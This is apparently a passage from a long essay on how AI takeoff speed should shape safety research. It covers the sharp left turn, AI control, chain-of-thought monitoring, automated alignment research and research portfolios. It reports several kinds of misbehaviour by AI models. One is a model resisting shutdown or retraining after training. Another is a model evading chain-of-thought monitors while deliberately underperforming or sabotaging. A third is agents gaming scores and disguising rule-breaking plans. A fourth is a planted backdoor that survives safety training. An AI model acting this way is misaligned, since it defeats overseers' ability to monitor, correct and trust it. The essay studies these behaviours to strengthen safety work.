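But this evidence mostly shows what happens when developers make the same kind of model bigger. Shah and colleagues accept that a new training technique could produce a discontinuous improvement, though they think it unlikely. They also warn that outsiders could find a better way to use a model that is already available, giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety. During a takeoff, huge numbers of AI researchers would be looking for these kinds of improvement.

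Continuity relative to inputs helps only if safety work speeds up too. Suppose automated research produces a year's progress in AI capabilities every month. If safety work also goes twelve times faster, each new model gets as much preparation as before. If safety work goes only three times faster because people have to check the results, each model gets a quarter as much. For this reason, Shah and colleagues expect to need a lot of AI help with safety planning and monitoring. In a fast takeoff, their plan therefore depends both on capabilities advancing in small steps and on how much of the new research labour a company gives to safety.

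### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argued that the methods developers now use will fail when they matter most. He expects that an AI system will at some point start to perform well far outside its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific practice, but that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He called this a "sharp left turn".

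Soares's reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, so training on almost any task tends to make models more generally competent. Nothing comparable pushes their goals towards what their developers want. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection gave people appetites that led them to reproduce, but once people could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. Similarly, a model might let its operators shut it down throughout training, then resist once it understands that shutdown would interfere with its goals.

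*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues without relying mainly on evolution that models tend to correct errors in their abilities but not errors in their values. Suppose a model wrongly learns that answers to problems with logarithms almost always start with a 2. When it designs a bridge, the calculations won't fit together, so it will look for the mistake and fix it. Now suppose training meant to make a model nice also teaches it to want to make people psychologically dependent on it. That desire causes no problems with the bridge, and the model has no reason to remove it unless it already wants to.

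*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) replied that humanity's sudden rise had a cause that AI development lacks. When other animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, but humans can pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, so even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers already put most of their computing power into long training runs, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning for a model to unlock.

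In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that explaining one historical case doesn't make it worthless as evidence about others. That is fair, but Pope's explanation does make the human case a poor guide to how abruptly AI will improve. His explanation weakens the Goodfire essay's argument less, because the difference between errors in ability and errors in values doesn't depend on how people evolved.

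Pope still considers fast takeoff possible, through AI systems either doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He expects that developers will be able to experiment with both processes in advance and that most alignment methods will keep working. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and would not expect a catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. Most of those advances, such as better use of memory during training, were ordinary improvements made by people. His examples are some evidence that today's methods survive upgrades, but much weaker evidence that they would survive a large jump in capability.

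Another reply is that people can say what they want more easily than they can work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still oppose making one. A model that learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things no human knows how to do. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) attributes this argument to Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge. Byrnes finds it more convincing while people remain closely involved. He worries about AI systems that come up with ideas, select the good ones and build on them indefinitely without human help. Such systems would keep discovering options their trainers never considered.

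Byrnes wrote that the AI models then available to the public could not learn without outside help to any significant degree. He thought models would probably gain this ability more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years, but expected people to waste that time. A commenter argued that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes answered that models could also become more capable by learning on their own, even if developers did not build better ones. He noted that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He had said earlier that observing models from before the change can't settle whether optimism about what follows is justified.

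Soares's argument is hard to test because he expects little new evidence in advance, and he admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing models pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't say what those thresholds are. His argument is a good reason not to assume that trained behaviour will carry over automatically as capability rises, but a weaker reason to expect all safety methods to fail at once, since some models might generalise well enough to show the problem before any could take over.

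Soares thinks AI systems improving themselves is only one way the turn could happen. The turn could come in either kind of takeoff, and in both it would damage most of the methods in the table. In a follow-up, Soares argued that current research mostly neglects the problem. If he is right, work on keeping a model's goals stable as it learns would be valuable at either speed. Someone who gives him a 20% chance of being right should value methods that assume stable goals about a fifth less, and less still in a fast takeoff if jumps are more likely there.

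### Control needs time

Control methods try to prevent harm even if training has failed and the model can't be trusted. Shah and colleagues compare such a model to an untrustworthy employee, whose access a company would limit and whose work it would monitor. Control requires the company's defences to be stronger than the model's ability to defeat them, which is harder to guarantee as capability rises. Better AI systems also make better monitors, but only if they are trustworthy.

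Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats safety partly as controlling AI systems' motivations and options well enough to use their labour. On this view, control is most valuable while models are capable enough to do useful safety research but can still be contained, and it achieves less if that period is short.

Suppose control works for the first fifth of takeoff in the earlier example, where 1% of a million AI researchers work on safety. In a ten-year takeoff, that is two years, enough for 20,000 researcher-years of safety work. In a ten-week takeoff, it is two weeks, enough for about 385. If people had already done 10,000 researcher-years before takeoff, the work done under control would triple the total in the gradual case and add 4% in the fast one. In the logarithmic model described earlier, with a difficulty somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years,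 the chance of success would rise by 16 percentage points in the gradual case and by half a point in the fast one.

Even a takeoff that lasts many years could include a single jump that takes models from too weak to help with safety research to too strong to contain. The company would then get no safety research from models it could control. Byrnes suspects something like this. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers 50% more productive, but thinks tenfold gains will come only from systems that have already made the dangerous transition. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that useful help can come earlier than that. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and alignment research has fewer of those.

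Control is also useful apart from the research it makes possible, because it can prevent a disaster during those two weeks or reveal misbehaviour that persuades a company to stop. For a fast takeoff, the company would need to have the control system running beforehand. If installation takes a month, a two-week control period will end before the system is ready.

### Reasoning that people can read

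One of the most convenient ways to monitor current models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. People and weaker AI systems can often follow this reasoning even when they couldn't have produced it. But it can become less useful for monitoring from one model to the next, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported in September.

OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could evade the monitors when deliberately underperforming, and sometimes did so on sabotage tasks.

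These results don't show that Astra tries to deceive people in ordinary use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in text that looked ordinary, so it thinks the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But when a model is harder to monitor, a fall in flags is weaker evidence that it is behaving well. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

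New architectures could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without expressing it in text. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, people might eventually be unable to read models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

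In a gradual takeoff, companies would have time to negotiate such a standard and see what they lost by following it. In a fast one, AI researchers might find a more efficient but unreadable design within weeks, and a company in a race would be tempted to use it. A standard would probably help only if companies had agreed on it before takeoff began.

### Where early work would add most

An extra researcher can probably add little to ordinary training with human feedback, because companies already pay for it to make their models more helpful. Extra work on basic monitoring is also becoming less valuable as companies do more of it themselves. For example, OpenAI now checks for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, even though it says this takes significant computing power.

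It seems more valuable to find out how far a student model's abilities can exceed its supervisor's before AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation stop working. Researchers could pair models of different abilities, widen the gap between supervisor and student, and record where supervision fails on tasks whose answers they already know. The results would give a company some basis for deciding how big a step in capability to take. This would help at either speed, but probably more in a fast takeoff, when nobody would have time to run the full set of experiments. Results from today's models might not hold for much stronger ones, so researchers would have to repeat a few of the tests during takeoff.

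Debate also needs early work if it is to help in a fast takeoff. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of it in a leading general-purpose model, and a ten-week takeoff would be a bad time to try it for the first time. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, Shah and colleagues concentrate on "anytime" methods, which developers can quickly add to the way they already build models. Such methods also suit a fast takeoff.

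Shah and colleagues also support slower work that might offer stronger safety, such as mathematical verification and a scientific theory of how neural networks learn. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for Scientist AI, since a private company that accepted the loss of performance would risk falling behind. A government programme to build a new kind of AI would probably also take years, so unless it starts well before takeoff, it would help mainly if takeoff is gradual.

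## Will automated research make today's safety work redundant?

The case for most of the early work recommended so far rests on the assumption that people will have to do it. But AI systems may soon do most safety research, and they could then repeat many of today's projects in days. Such a project is useful until then, and afterwards it saves the AI systems a few days. The work that keeps its value either lets these systems start doing research sooner or lets people tell whether the systems' results are right.

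### How much could they redo?

In the earlier example, 1% of a million automated researchers work on safety. Those 10,000 do about 27 researcher-years of work a day, so they could repeat one person's ten-year programme in about nine hours, if they can divide up the work. They would take a year to repeat all 10,000 researcher-years of work that people did before takeoff.

Spending a year redoing the existing work would take up a tenth of a ten-year takeoff, which would be a nuisance but not a disaster. In a ten-week takeoff, the same workforce would do only about 1,900 researcher-years of work, less than a fifth of what people had already done. The redundancy argument is therefore much stronger for a gradual takeoff, even though a fast one may have just as many automated researchers working at any given time.

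The order of the work matters too. If all other work has to wait three days for a missing result, the delay takes up 4% of a ten-week takeoff but less than 0.1% of a ten-year one. If no other work depends on the result, its absence does very little harm at either speed. A researcher who expects a fast takeoff should therefore prefer projects that many others will build on.

Automated researchers may also become useful long before takeoff, so even a ten-week takeoff could follow several years of automated safety work. The redundancy argument would then apply to fast takeoff as well. The argument depends on how long people have AI systems that are good enough to do the research and safe enough to use, and takeoff is only part of that period.

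### What they can already do

The clearest evidence comes from attempts to fix known faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions).

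For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, submitted the code to an AI monitor, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results but could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

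The evaluator tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method closed on each. It combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. It also disqualified methods that clearly reduced general ability.

For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

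The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the people received $150 an hour.

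Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents. The people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas, given more time and resources.

Human suggestions didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature. In a separate test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though with only one run per condition. And 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy built on an approach people published in 2023. So earlier human research probably did help the agents.

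People also supplied the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and validated each benchmark extensively before using it. When the agents worked against a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. Researchers who built good sycophancy benchmarks helped make the two-day run possible, while those who spent last year on yet another training fix for sycophancy were competing with it.

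In another experiment, the automated researcher was slightly weaker than the model it was trying to improve. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a simulated behaviour audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The earlier example of forty versions in four months allows three days for each version, which is just enough time for 60 hours of work.

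This result is promising for a fast takeoff that proceeds in small steps, but it is little evidence about large jumps. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the scores. Nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

A fast takeoff would also make it harder to study faults that are slow to appear. With 30 minutes of training per attempt, an agent could make at most 96 attempts in two days. But if a fault shows up only after a model has worked on a task for two days, a ten-week takeoff allows 35 attempts in a row. Running more attempts in parallel would help, but the agent couldn't use the results of one to improve another running at the same time. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will progress more slowly than capability research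 because feedback on capability is easier to get.

### Can people trust the results?

Automated researchers have done less well on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But these judges were unusually well qualified because they had already worked on the same questions, and most studies that AI systems write during a takeoff would not have such judges.

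Automated research could obviously fail if the AIs sabotage it or can't find a solution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it could also fail in another way. Many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success, and many of these are hard for people to supervise. The automated researchers could therefore make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A company would then train its next model using a method it wrongly believes works.

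More automated research does not necessarily reduce the risk of an undetected mistake. If ten copies of the same model write ten studies that agree, all ten studies may contain the same mistake. A fast takeoff leaves people fewer chances to discover it before a model is dangerous.

Clear scoring makes at least some misconduct easier to catch. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

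In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks people have a real chance of safely automating alignment research, and that the main obstacles are evaluating the work and preventing AI systems from deliberately undermining it. People may also have too little time or devote too few resources to it. He expects experimental research to be easier to evaluate than conceptual research, such as arguments about how a much more capable system would behave. People could therefore automate experiments first and use them to find better ways to supervise automated conceptual research.

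This plan has two stages, and a ten-week takeoff may be too short for both. If people want to rely on automated conceptual research during a fast takeoff, they should probably finish most of the first stage beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, they could spend a few years on the first stage and still have time for the second.

Checking also requires people. If a person needs a month to check what an automated researcher produces in a year, 10,000 automated researchers would keep about 830 people busy full time. If checking takes a day, about 40 people would be enough. The number of people needed is the same whether takeoff lasts ten weeks or ten years, but only a ten-year takeoff leaves time to train them. Methods that make checking faster are therefore especially valuable if takeoff is fast.

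### What if safety research needs time more than compute?

Adding automated researchers helps less if giving them more compute doesn't speed up research much. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, explored this in several models of takeoff in late 2026 (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). Gan defines takeoff as the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, which is too long to count as fast and too short to count as gradual.

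In the model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The rate of learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets:

*learning rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share of compute ÷ 5%)*

At the normal share of 5%, the rate is 1. Giving safety all of the compute multiplies its share by 20, but the rate rises only to 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.74. The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns from models already in use.

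At the normal rate, a month of research removes 8.3% of the danger from all later models. If the same rates applied to a fast takeoff, today's work would be far from redundant, because halving the danger takes 2.9 months even with all compute on safety, longer than a ten-week takeoff. Even in the 18-month version, a head start of one normal month of learning would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

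But Gan's assumptions largely produce this result. The company's compute grows eightfold during the 18 months, and better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute. The basic version assumes that neither change speeds up safety research, which anyone making the redundancy argument would dispute.

The inputs are assumptions and judgments, not estimates from data. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the square root and the 5% share. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan set the productivity of that research to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could cut the risk to 40%.

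Gan also tries versions in which safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or in which early findings partly stop applying. He then asks when a company should pause capability research for 12 months and give the compute to safety research. Month 0 is the start of takeoff.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause, 18-month takeoff | Best month to pause, 36-month takeoff |
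|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 0 |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 21.3 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 26.1 |

Tripling productivity doesn't make waiting worthwhile if early knowledge keeps its value, because knowledge gained at the start protects people throughout takeoff. If productivity triples and half of that knowledge fades, waiting until the best month lowers the chance of catastrophe by a further 3.1 percentage points in the 18-month takeoff and 6.2 in the 36-month one. A longer takeoff therefore strengthens the case for delaying research, as in the simpler arithmetic above.

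These results are about research during takeoff, so they apply only loosely to work done now. Tripling is also modest compared with what millions of automated researchers might achieve, and a much larger increase would favour waiting more strongly. The 36-month version can't show whether a longer takeoff is safer, because Gan adjusts the danger so that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is still 75%.

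The benefit of extra safety compute depends on the length of takeoff. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) looks at companies that free up this compute by serving customers less. For the same percentage loss of service during takeoff, the best schedule he found leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe in an 18-month takeoff and 25% in a 36-month one, where the additional research has twice as long to build up.

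Gan also asks how a regulator could permanently divide compute before anyone knows how safety research will work. He considers 13 possibilities, which differ in factors such as how productive the research is and how well its findings transfer to stronger models. The regulator chooses the division that minimizes its worst regret, the gap between its choice and the best one available to someone who knew the answer. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also speed up capability research, that gap is never more than 0.28 percentage points. When Gan varies the other assumptions, the largest gap is 1.13 points, in a nine-month takeoff.

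In the model, a company could commit a share of its compute to safety without first knowing which projects will succeed. Choosing the right share is harder if safety work also speeds up capability research, as building better agents for running experiments probably would. The worst regret is then roughly 5 to 8 points. Even with low regret, the risk can be high. If danger continues after takeoff, one of these near-optimal choices still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

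Competition would shorten the time available for research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three racing companies and finds that they finish takeoff in 18 months, while a common limit on capability research would extend it to 69 months. The limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. If the companies keep racing but each gives 25% of its compute to safety, the chance falls only to 54%. Gan sets the strength of the rivalry so that the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't independent evidence of how fast they would go. Extra time looks so much better than extra compute partly because five times the compute share produces only 1.6 times the learning.

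### What has to exist before takeoff

The table sorts today's work by how easily automated researchers could replace it.

| Work people could do now | Could automated researchers redo it? | What would slow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Training fixes for faults with good benchmarks | Probably, within days | Very little |
| Detailed maps of one model's internals | Probably, and each new model needs its own | Computing power |
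| Benchmarks for faults that are hard to measure | Partly | Noticing the fault and confirming that the test measures it |
| Datasets of human judgments and working times | No | People work no faster during a takeoff |
| Methods for checking AI-written research | Partly | People need independent reasons to trust the methods |
| Agreements on access to compute | No | Negotiating with a company in the middle of a race |
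| Trained reviewers and research managers | No | Learning takes months or years |

The benchmarks will eventually stop being useful, as other tests do, and Chen and colleagues note that people have to adapt them for each model. A tested procedure for turning a few examples of bad behaviour into a reliable benchmark would stay useful for longer. AI systems may eventually do this too, though METR's trial suggests they can't do it well yet. Researchers could also look for faults that are rare or minor in current models but might become dangerous in stronger ones, since an automated researcher can't work on a fault that nobody has noticed.

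Developing methods for checking AI-written research is probably the best project on the list for a fast takeoff. Researchers could plant errors, including conceptual ones, in studies and measure how many of those errors human reviewers find with and without AI help. They could repeat the test with AI systems from different companies to see which systems miss the same errors. A company would then already have a procedure it could rerun on stronger models when takeoff began.

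In a gradual takeoff, people could develop much of this while automated researchers were already active, so early work would be less likely to decide the outcome.

Work that automated researchers will redo can still be worth doing because people learn from it. A student who spends this year on a training fix for sycophancy may see agents reproduce it in two days. But the student will have learned how such fixes go wrong, and may become one of the few hundred people who can check the agents' work.

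## How do correlations between payoffs change the best mix?

A funder who backs several projects also has to consider whether they will succeed and fail together. For example, two methods that need years of testing may both work in a gradual takeoff and both fail in a fast one. It is often right to spread the money over projects with different weaknesses, but sometimes correlation makes no difference, and sometimes it helps if projects succeed and fail together.

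### When correlation makes no difference

Suppose payoffs simply add up. The expected total is then the sum of the expected payoffs:

*E[A + B] = E[A] + E[B]*

where E means the average over scenarios, weighted by probability. The equation holds however strongly the two payoffs are correlated. The table applies it to the invented projects A, B and C from earlier, with fast and gradual takeoff equally likely. It assumes that a second unit of effort on a project achieves as much as the first.

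| Two units of effort | Payoff if fast | Payoff if gradual | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on A, one on B | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Both on B | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Both on C | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Funding both A and B does about equally well at either takeoff speed, while the result of putting everything on B depends on the speed. Putting everything on B still has the higher expected payoff, so a funder who cares only about expected payoff should prefer it.

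Financial investors usually wouldn't. In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to choose a portfolio for someone who wants a high average return but dislikes variance, a measure of how widely returns are scattered. The variance of a pair is

*Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 × Cov(A, B)*

The last term contains the covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if two payoffs tend to be high in the same scenarios and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For A and B, the variances are 12.25 and 16 and the covariance is −14, so the variance of the pair is 0.25. An investor would give up some average return for this lower variance, because losing a dollar hurts more when you have fewer dollars.

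A safety funder has much less reason than a financial investor to hedge between fast and gradual takeoff. Suppose the two are equally likely. Research that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in a fast takeoff and 18 in a gradual one lowers the overall chance by 10 points, and so does research that cuts it by 10 points at either speed. Even a funder who is terrified of catastrophe should be indifferent between them, since catastrophe is equally likely either way.

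Diminishing returns are a separate reason to spread effort. If the second unit of effort on B achieves less than the first, it may be better used on A or C, even if the payoffs are uncorrelated. Correlation matters only when the value of one success depends on what else has happened.

### When one success is enough

Suppose two research teams are each trying to build a tool that reveals hidden objectives. If one tool works, the second adds little, so the combined value of their work depends mainly on the chance that at least one team succeeds.

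Suppose fast and gradual takeoff are equally likely, and every project has a 30% chance of success overall. A project that works only in a gradual takeoff must then have a 60% chance of success there, while a general project has a 30% chance at either speed. Suppose also that, within each scenario, projects succeed or fail independently of each other.

| Pair of projects | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
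|---|---|---|
| Both for gradual takeoff | 42% | 18% |
| Both general | 51% | 9% |
| One for each speed | 60% | 0% |

If takeoff is gradual, two projects designed for it both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so at least one succeeds 84% of the time. Neither can succeed if takeoff is fast, and gradual takeoff has a 50% chance, so the pair's overall chance of success is 42%. Even perfect projects for gradual takeoff couldn't raise that above 50%. Two general projects both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so at least one succeeds 51% of the time. One project for each speed gives a 60% chance of success whichever takeoff happens.

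All three pairs have the same expected number of successes, 0.6. The first pair wastes the most because its successes tend to occur together, which makes the second one redundant.

A funder should accept somewhat weaker projects to avoid that waste. If each project in the last pair had a 45% chance of success at its own takeoff speed instead of 60%, its overall chance would be only 22.5%. The pair would still have a 45% chance of at least one success, compared with 42% for two gradual-takeoff projects that each have a 30% chance overall.

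The ranking also depends on how likely each speed is. With the same success rates at each speed, two projects for gradual takeoff do better than one for each speed once the chance of gradual takeoff passes about 71%. At the 75% used earlier, their chance of success is 63%, compared with 60% for one of each. Strong enough evidence for one speed can therefore make it better to aim both projects at that speed than to cover both.

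The 51% for two general projects is also less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that they fail for unrelated reasons. If both depend on models writing out their reasoning in readable English, they may work at either takeoff speed but both fail if a developer adopts a design whose reasoning people can't read. If the two projects always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 30%, the lowest for any pair here.

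### When both have to work

A tool that finds a hidden fault doesn't prevent a catastrophe unless somebody can repair the fault or is willing to shut the model down. Economists call work on finding faults and work on acting on them complements, whereas two tools that do the same job are substitutes.

For complements, the last column is the relevant one, and the ranking reverses. Two projects for gradual takeoff both succeed 18% of the time, and two general projects both succeed 9% of the time. One project for each speed never both succeed, because a detector that works only in a gradual takeoff, for example, can't be used with a repair method that works only in a fast one.

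The reversal isn't a coincidence. For any two projects,

*chance of at least one success = chance of A + chance of B − chance of both*

Each project here has a 30% chance of success, so the two columns always add up to 60%. Raising the chance that both succeed therefore lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by the same amount. Covariance is the chance that both succeed minus the 9% that independence would give. It is +9 percentage points for the first pair, 0 for the second and −9 for the third.

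Portfolios often contain both relationships. Suppose a funder can back two detectors and two repair methods, with the same success rates as before, and needs at least one of each to work.

| Four projects | Chance of a working detector and a working repair method |
|---|---|
| Detectors for gradual takeoff, repair methods for fast takeoff | 0% |
| All general | 26% |
| All for gradual takeoff | 35% |
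| One detector and one repair method for each speed | 36% |

The best mix funds a complete set for each speed, because the detector and repair method in each set work in the same scenario, while the two sets cover different scenarios. The worst mix has the same number of projects for each speed as the best one, so a funder who checked only that money was evenly divided between fast and gradual takeoff would see no difference between the top and bottom rows.

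But the lead over putting everything on gradual takeoff is tiny, and it disappears once gradual takeoff is more than about 51% likely. Spreading complementary research across scenarios is expensive because each scenario needs its own full set. With a small budget, it may be better to complete one set before starting another.

Much safety work probably depends on other work in this way. An early-warning test needs a prepared response, and automated researchers need people who can check their results. The most valuable new project may therefore be whichever part is missing, even if it looks unremarkable alone. Few pairs of projects are fully redundant or fully dependent on each other, though. Two detectors may find different faults, in which case the second still helps after the first has worked, and a repair method might remove some faults that nobody has found.

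### Ten safeguards with one weakness

Safety engineers in industries such as nuclear power rely on defence in depth, which layers several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. The layers are substitutes, since one working layer is enough. The researcher James Reason pictured them as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through only where the holes line up.

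Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, which is no better than using one of the ten and ten times worse than using a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

Real safeguards are presumably neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated, but even a small shared weakness can make it far more likely that they all fail. Suppose each of ten safeguards has a 10% overall chance of failing. Some condition, such as a large capability jump, has a 1% chance of occurring and defeats all ten at once. Otherwise, they fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then almost exactly 1%, a hundred million times higher than if they were fully independent.

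An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not reduce that 1%, but one that the jump doesn't affect would halve it, even if it failed half the time. This is why Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail alongside the rest. They find that the common training methods share most of their failure modes, which suggests that such techniques are scarce.

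There is some experimental evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which researchers planted a backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. Training on human feedback, fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and training against adversarial prompts did not remove it, even when combined. However, this is evidence about only one kind of fault, which the researchers had introduced deliberately.

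Some methods also can't be combined. Training on human or AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and steering a model's activations fit the way companies now build models, by teaching most abilities first and adjusting behaviour afterwards. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. A company might have to choose between the two groups, in which case funding both would give it one set of safeguards to use and another in reserve.

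A backup method can still be worth having. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve, so that a developer whose models began to resist being shut down could switch to a way of training that makes this less likely. But switching may require a new training run, and there would be time for that in a ten-year takeoff but not in a ten-week one. A backup that is useful in a gradual takeoff can therefore lose its value in a fast one, because the company has no time to replace the method it picked first.

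### Payoffs that follow need

Correlation can matter even for a single project, if the project works best where the danger is greatest. For any measure of how well a project works and how much it is needed,

*E[effect × need] = E[effect] × E[need] + Cov(effect, need)*

Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

Economists have studied correlated payoffs in charitable investing. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) asked how a foundation should invest in companies whose business it opposes. She described a strategy called "mission hedging", in which a foundation that fights lung cancer might benefit from holding extra tobacco shares. If smoking rises, the shares gain value when the foundation needs more money.

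Her main result compares two investments, *j* and *k*. Moving a little money from *k* to *j* changes the foundation's expected success in proportion to

*Cov(value of a dollar, return on j − return on k) + E[value of a dollar] × E[return on j − return on k]*

The first term is the gain from having money when a dollar does more good. The second is the difference in average returns, which may have the opposite sign.

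*A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’* gives a climate example. Fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. The two cases are equally likely, so the shares earn $35,000 on average, less than the $50,000 expected from an ordinary portfolio. Assuming the ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 in both cases, the fossil fuel shares are still the better choice if a dollar does more than four times as much good under severe warming as under mild warming.

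The hedge works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. A campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers. Each additional bit of damage can also do more harm than the one before, as when a species loses the last piece of its habitat. A campaign that helps a fixed number of people, each of whom matters equally, does as much good per dollar whether smoking is common or rare, so its funder would gain nothing from the hedge.

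Research can have the same pattern. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe is 50% if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is gradual. If each speed is equally likely, the average risk is 35%. Three projects each remove an average of 10% of whatever risk there is.

| Project | Share of risk removed, fast | Share of risk removed, gradual | Average effect × average need | Covariance | Actual cut in risk |
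|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For fast takeoff | 20% | 0% | 3.5 points | +1.5 | 5 points |
| General | 10% | 10% | 3.5 points | 0 | 3.5 points |
| For gradual takeoff | 0% | 20% | 3.5 points | −1.5 | 2 points |

Multiplying the averages would give the three projects equal ratings, although the first does two and a half times as much good as the last. Payoff, as defined at the start, already counts the cut in risk in each scenario, so adding a bonus for need would count need twice. The covariance matters when people estimate how well a project works separately from how bad the problem is.

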